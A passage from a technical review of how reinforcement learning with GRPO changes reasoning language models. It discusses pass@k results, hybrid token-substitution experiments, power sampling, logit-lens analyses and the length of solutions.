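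The two studies measure different things, and neither refutes the other. The rule that reward training preserves a model's internal geometry therefore remains unproven for reasoning models. A better test would train two copies of one base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO, until both had changed the same behaviour equally, and then compare their charts.

### Whether training adds abilities

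If reinforcement learning only made the base model's existing solutions more frequent, we would have less reason to expect new computation in any layer. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

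In 2025, Yue and others reported that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when each model gets many attempts at a problem. They concluded that the training mainly makes solutions the base model can already produce easier to sample. Du and colleagues cite two replies from the same year: Wen and others argue that such training does encourage correct reasoning, and Liu and others argue that prolonged training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

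In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also tested a hybrid similar to those in *Sparse but Critical*, in which the base model writes the text but takes the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, which was at about 4% of positions.

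| Writer | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| GRPO model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with GRPO model's tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 tries, as Yue and others would predict. Du and colleagues found the same on easier problems. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries.

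The base model's catching up in this way is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that makes 256 varied attempts will sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The base model averaged 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts at a problem, compared with 8.0 for the GRPO model. Someone who wanted one correct solution would also not know which of the 256 to trust.

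The hybrid scored 6.1 points higher than the GRPO model (interval 0.8 to 11.0), which suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 indicates. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance. Training seems to have taught the model useful choices but also made its solutions more alike. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the base model was unable to produce the hybrid's extra solutions.

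These experiments don't settle the dispute for the most capable current models, because they used models with at most 8 billion parameters and comparatively little reinforcement learning. GRPO can begin only with problems the model sometimes solves, but each round of training changes which problems those are, so later rounds can use harder ones.

### What simple edits can reproduce

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of turning the base model into the trained one, and these test the override reading quite directly. Each row gives single-try accuracy from a run with 16 attempts per problem.

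| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every reply with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token where the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the GRPO model's top token where the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Force "Wait" after certain formulas and headings | 4.5% |
| Add 2 to the logit of "Re", which often begins a check | 8.5% |
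| GRPO model, for comparison | 19.3% |

One fixed opening word recovers about a third of the gain, much as "To" did for the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained. The rest requires the right token in the right place. The GRPO model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution and the base model almost never does, yet forcing the base model to write it at fixed places halved its accuracy. In the successful hybrid solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the substituted tokens were ordinary words, and only 2.6% signaled pausing or checking.

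Making the base model favor its most probable solutions more strongly does not reproduce the gain on hard problems either. *Power sampling* raises the probability of each complete solution to some power, here 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two solutions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16. This raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the GRPO model. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that power sampling outperforms ordinary low-randomness sampling only where the base model already suits the task.

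The example with two solutions suggests why. If the solution with probability 0.6 is wrong, power sampling makes the error more common. Reinforcement learning uses the answer checker's results, so it can favour the less likely solution. But these experiments changed only the text, so they do not show whether the trained model identifies a promising solution in its middle or late layers.

### When the answer appears in the stack

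In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every second layer at the end of each step in a written solution and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In the nine models they studied, this probability was near chance in the early layers and often rose sharply close to the output.

The paper compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5 chat models of the same size and architecture. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model's answer emerged more distinctly in the late layers than the chat model's did, but at 7 billion the difference was much smaller. The main text gives no figure for either difference.

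This result can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The distilled models learned from solutions R1 wrote, so they mix the effects of R1's reinforcement learning with those of supervised fine-tuning. The models they were compared with also had their own post-training. The lens adds some uncertainty too, because it decodes late layers best in any model.

Late emergence fits all three readings in reasoning models, as it did in ordinary chat models. Zhou's layer exchange is more informative because it showed that the late layers of a Llama model distilled from R1 depend heavily on the state produced by that model's own earlier layers.

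Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring a model's effort by how late its predictions settle. For each token, they find the first layer at which the decoded distribution comes within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5 of the final one. If that layer is in the last 15%, they call the token a *deep-thinking token*. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late.

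In tests of eight variants of reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, the share of deep-thinking tokens in a solution had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy, whereas solution length had a correlation of −0.594.

Each of these correlations comes from only five points, because Chen, Peng and colleagues sorted the solutions into five groups and used the average accuracy of each. Grouping removes most of the scatter and makes a correlation look stronger than it is for individual solutions. The kind of text may also explain part of the correlation. A solution that goes astray may contain more connecting words, which settle early, while a direct one contains a higher share of calculated results. In that case, late settling would be correlated with accuracy without causing it.

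The measure is still useful for selecting among a model's solutions. Chen, Peng and colleagues generated the first 50 tokens of 48 solutions, kept the half with the most deep-thinking tokens and took a majority vote among those. On the 2025 AIME problems, this gave GPT-OSS-120B 94.7% accuracy with about half the computation of a vote among all 48, which gave 92.7%. But the study includes no base models, so it can't show whether reasoning training changed the depth at which tokens settle. To find out, researchers would have to compare settling depth on identical text before and after GRPO.

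### More tokens through the same layers

A prediction that settles in a late layer uses no more computation than one that settles early, because every token passes through all the layers. A model gets more computation by writing more tokens, and it can draw on everything it has written so far when it produces each new one.

The GRPO model of Zhang and colleagues changed most visibly in the length of its solutions. They averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model, so each answer took about twice as many forward passes. In a model with 36 layers, the additional tokens require about 117,000 more layer passes per answer.

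Some of the extra tokens do not contribute to the answer. Li and colleagues found that models often settled on an answer internally and then kept writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, final accuracy was essentially unchanged. Written reasoning as a whole still raised average accuracy across 35 combinations of model and test, from 27.0% when the models answered directly to 68.6%.

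Longer solutions are not always better. Length and accuracy are negatively correlated, partly because models write more about problems they are likely to get wrong. Reinforcement learning lengthens solutions only where length is rewarded. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, solutions to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to write only the answer, though it still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

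The hybrid helps show which layers carry out the added work. Its solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as many as the GRPO model's, and the base model's unchanged layers produced about 96% of those tokens. The trained model had to supply the rest, so its layers contain something that the base model's lack. Exchanging early and late layers between the two Qwen3-4B models would show which layers contain it.
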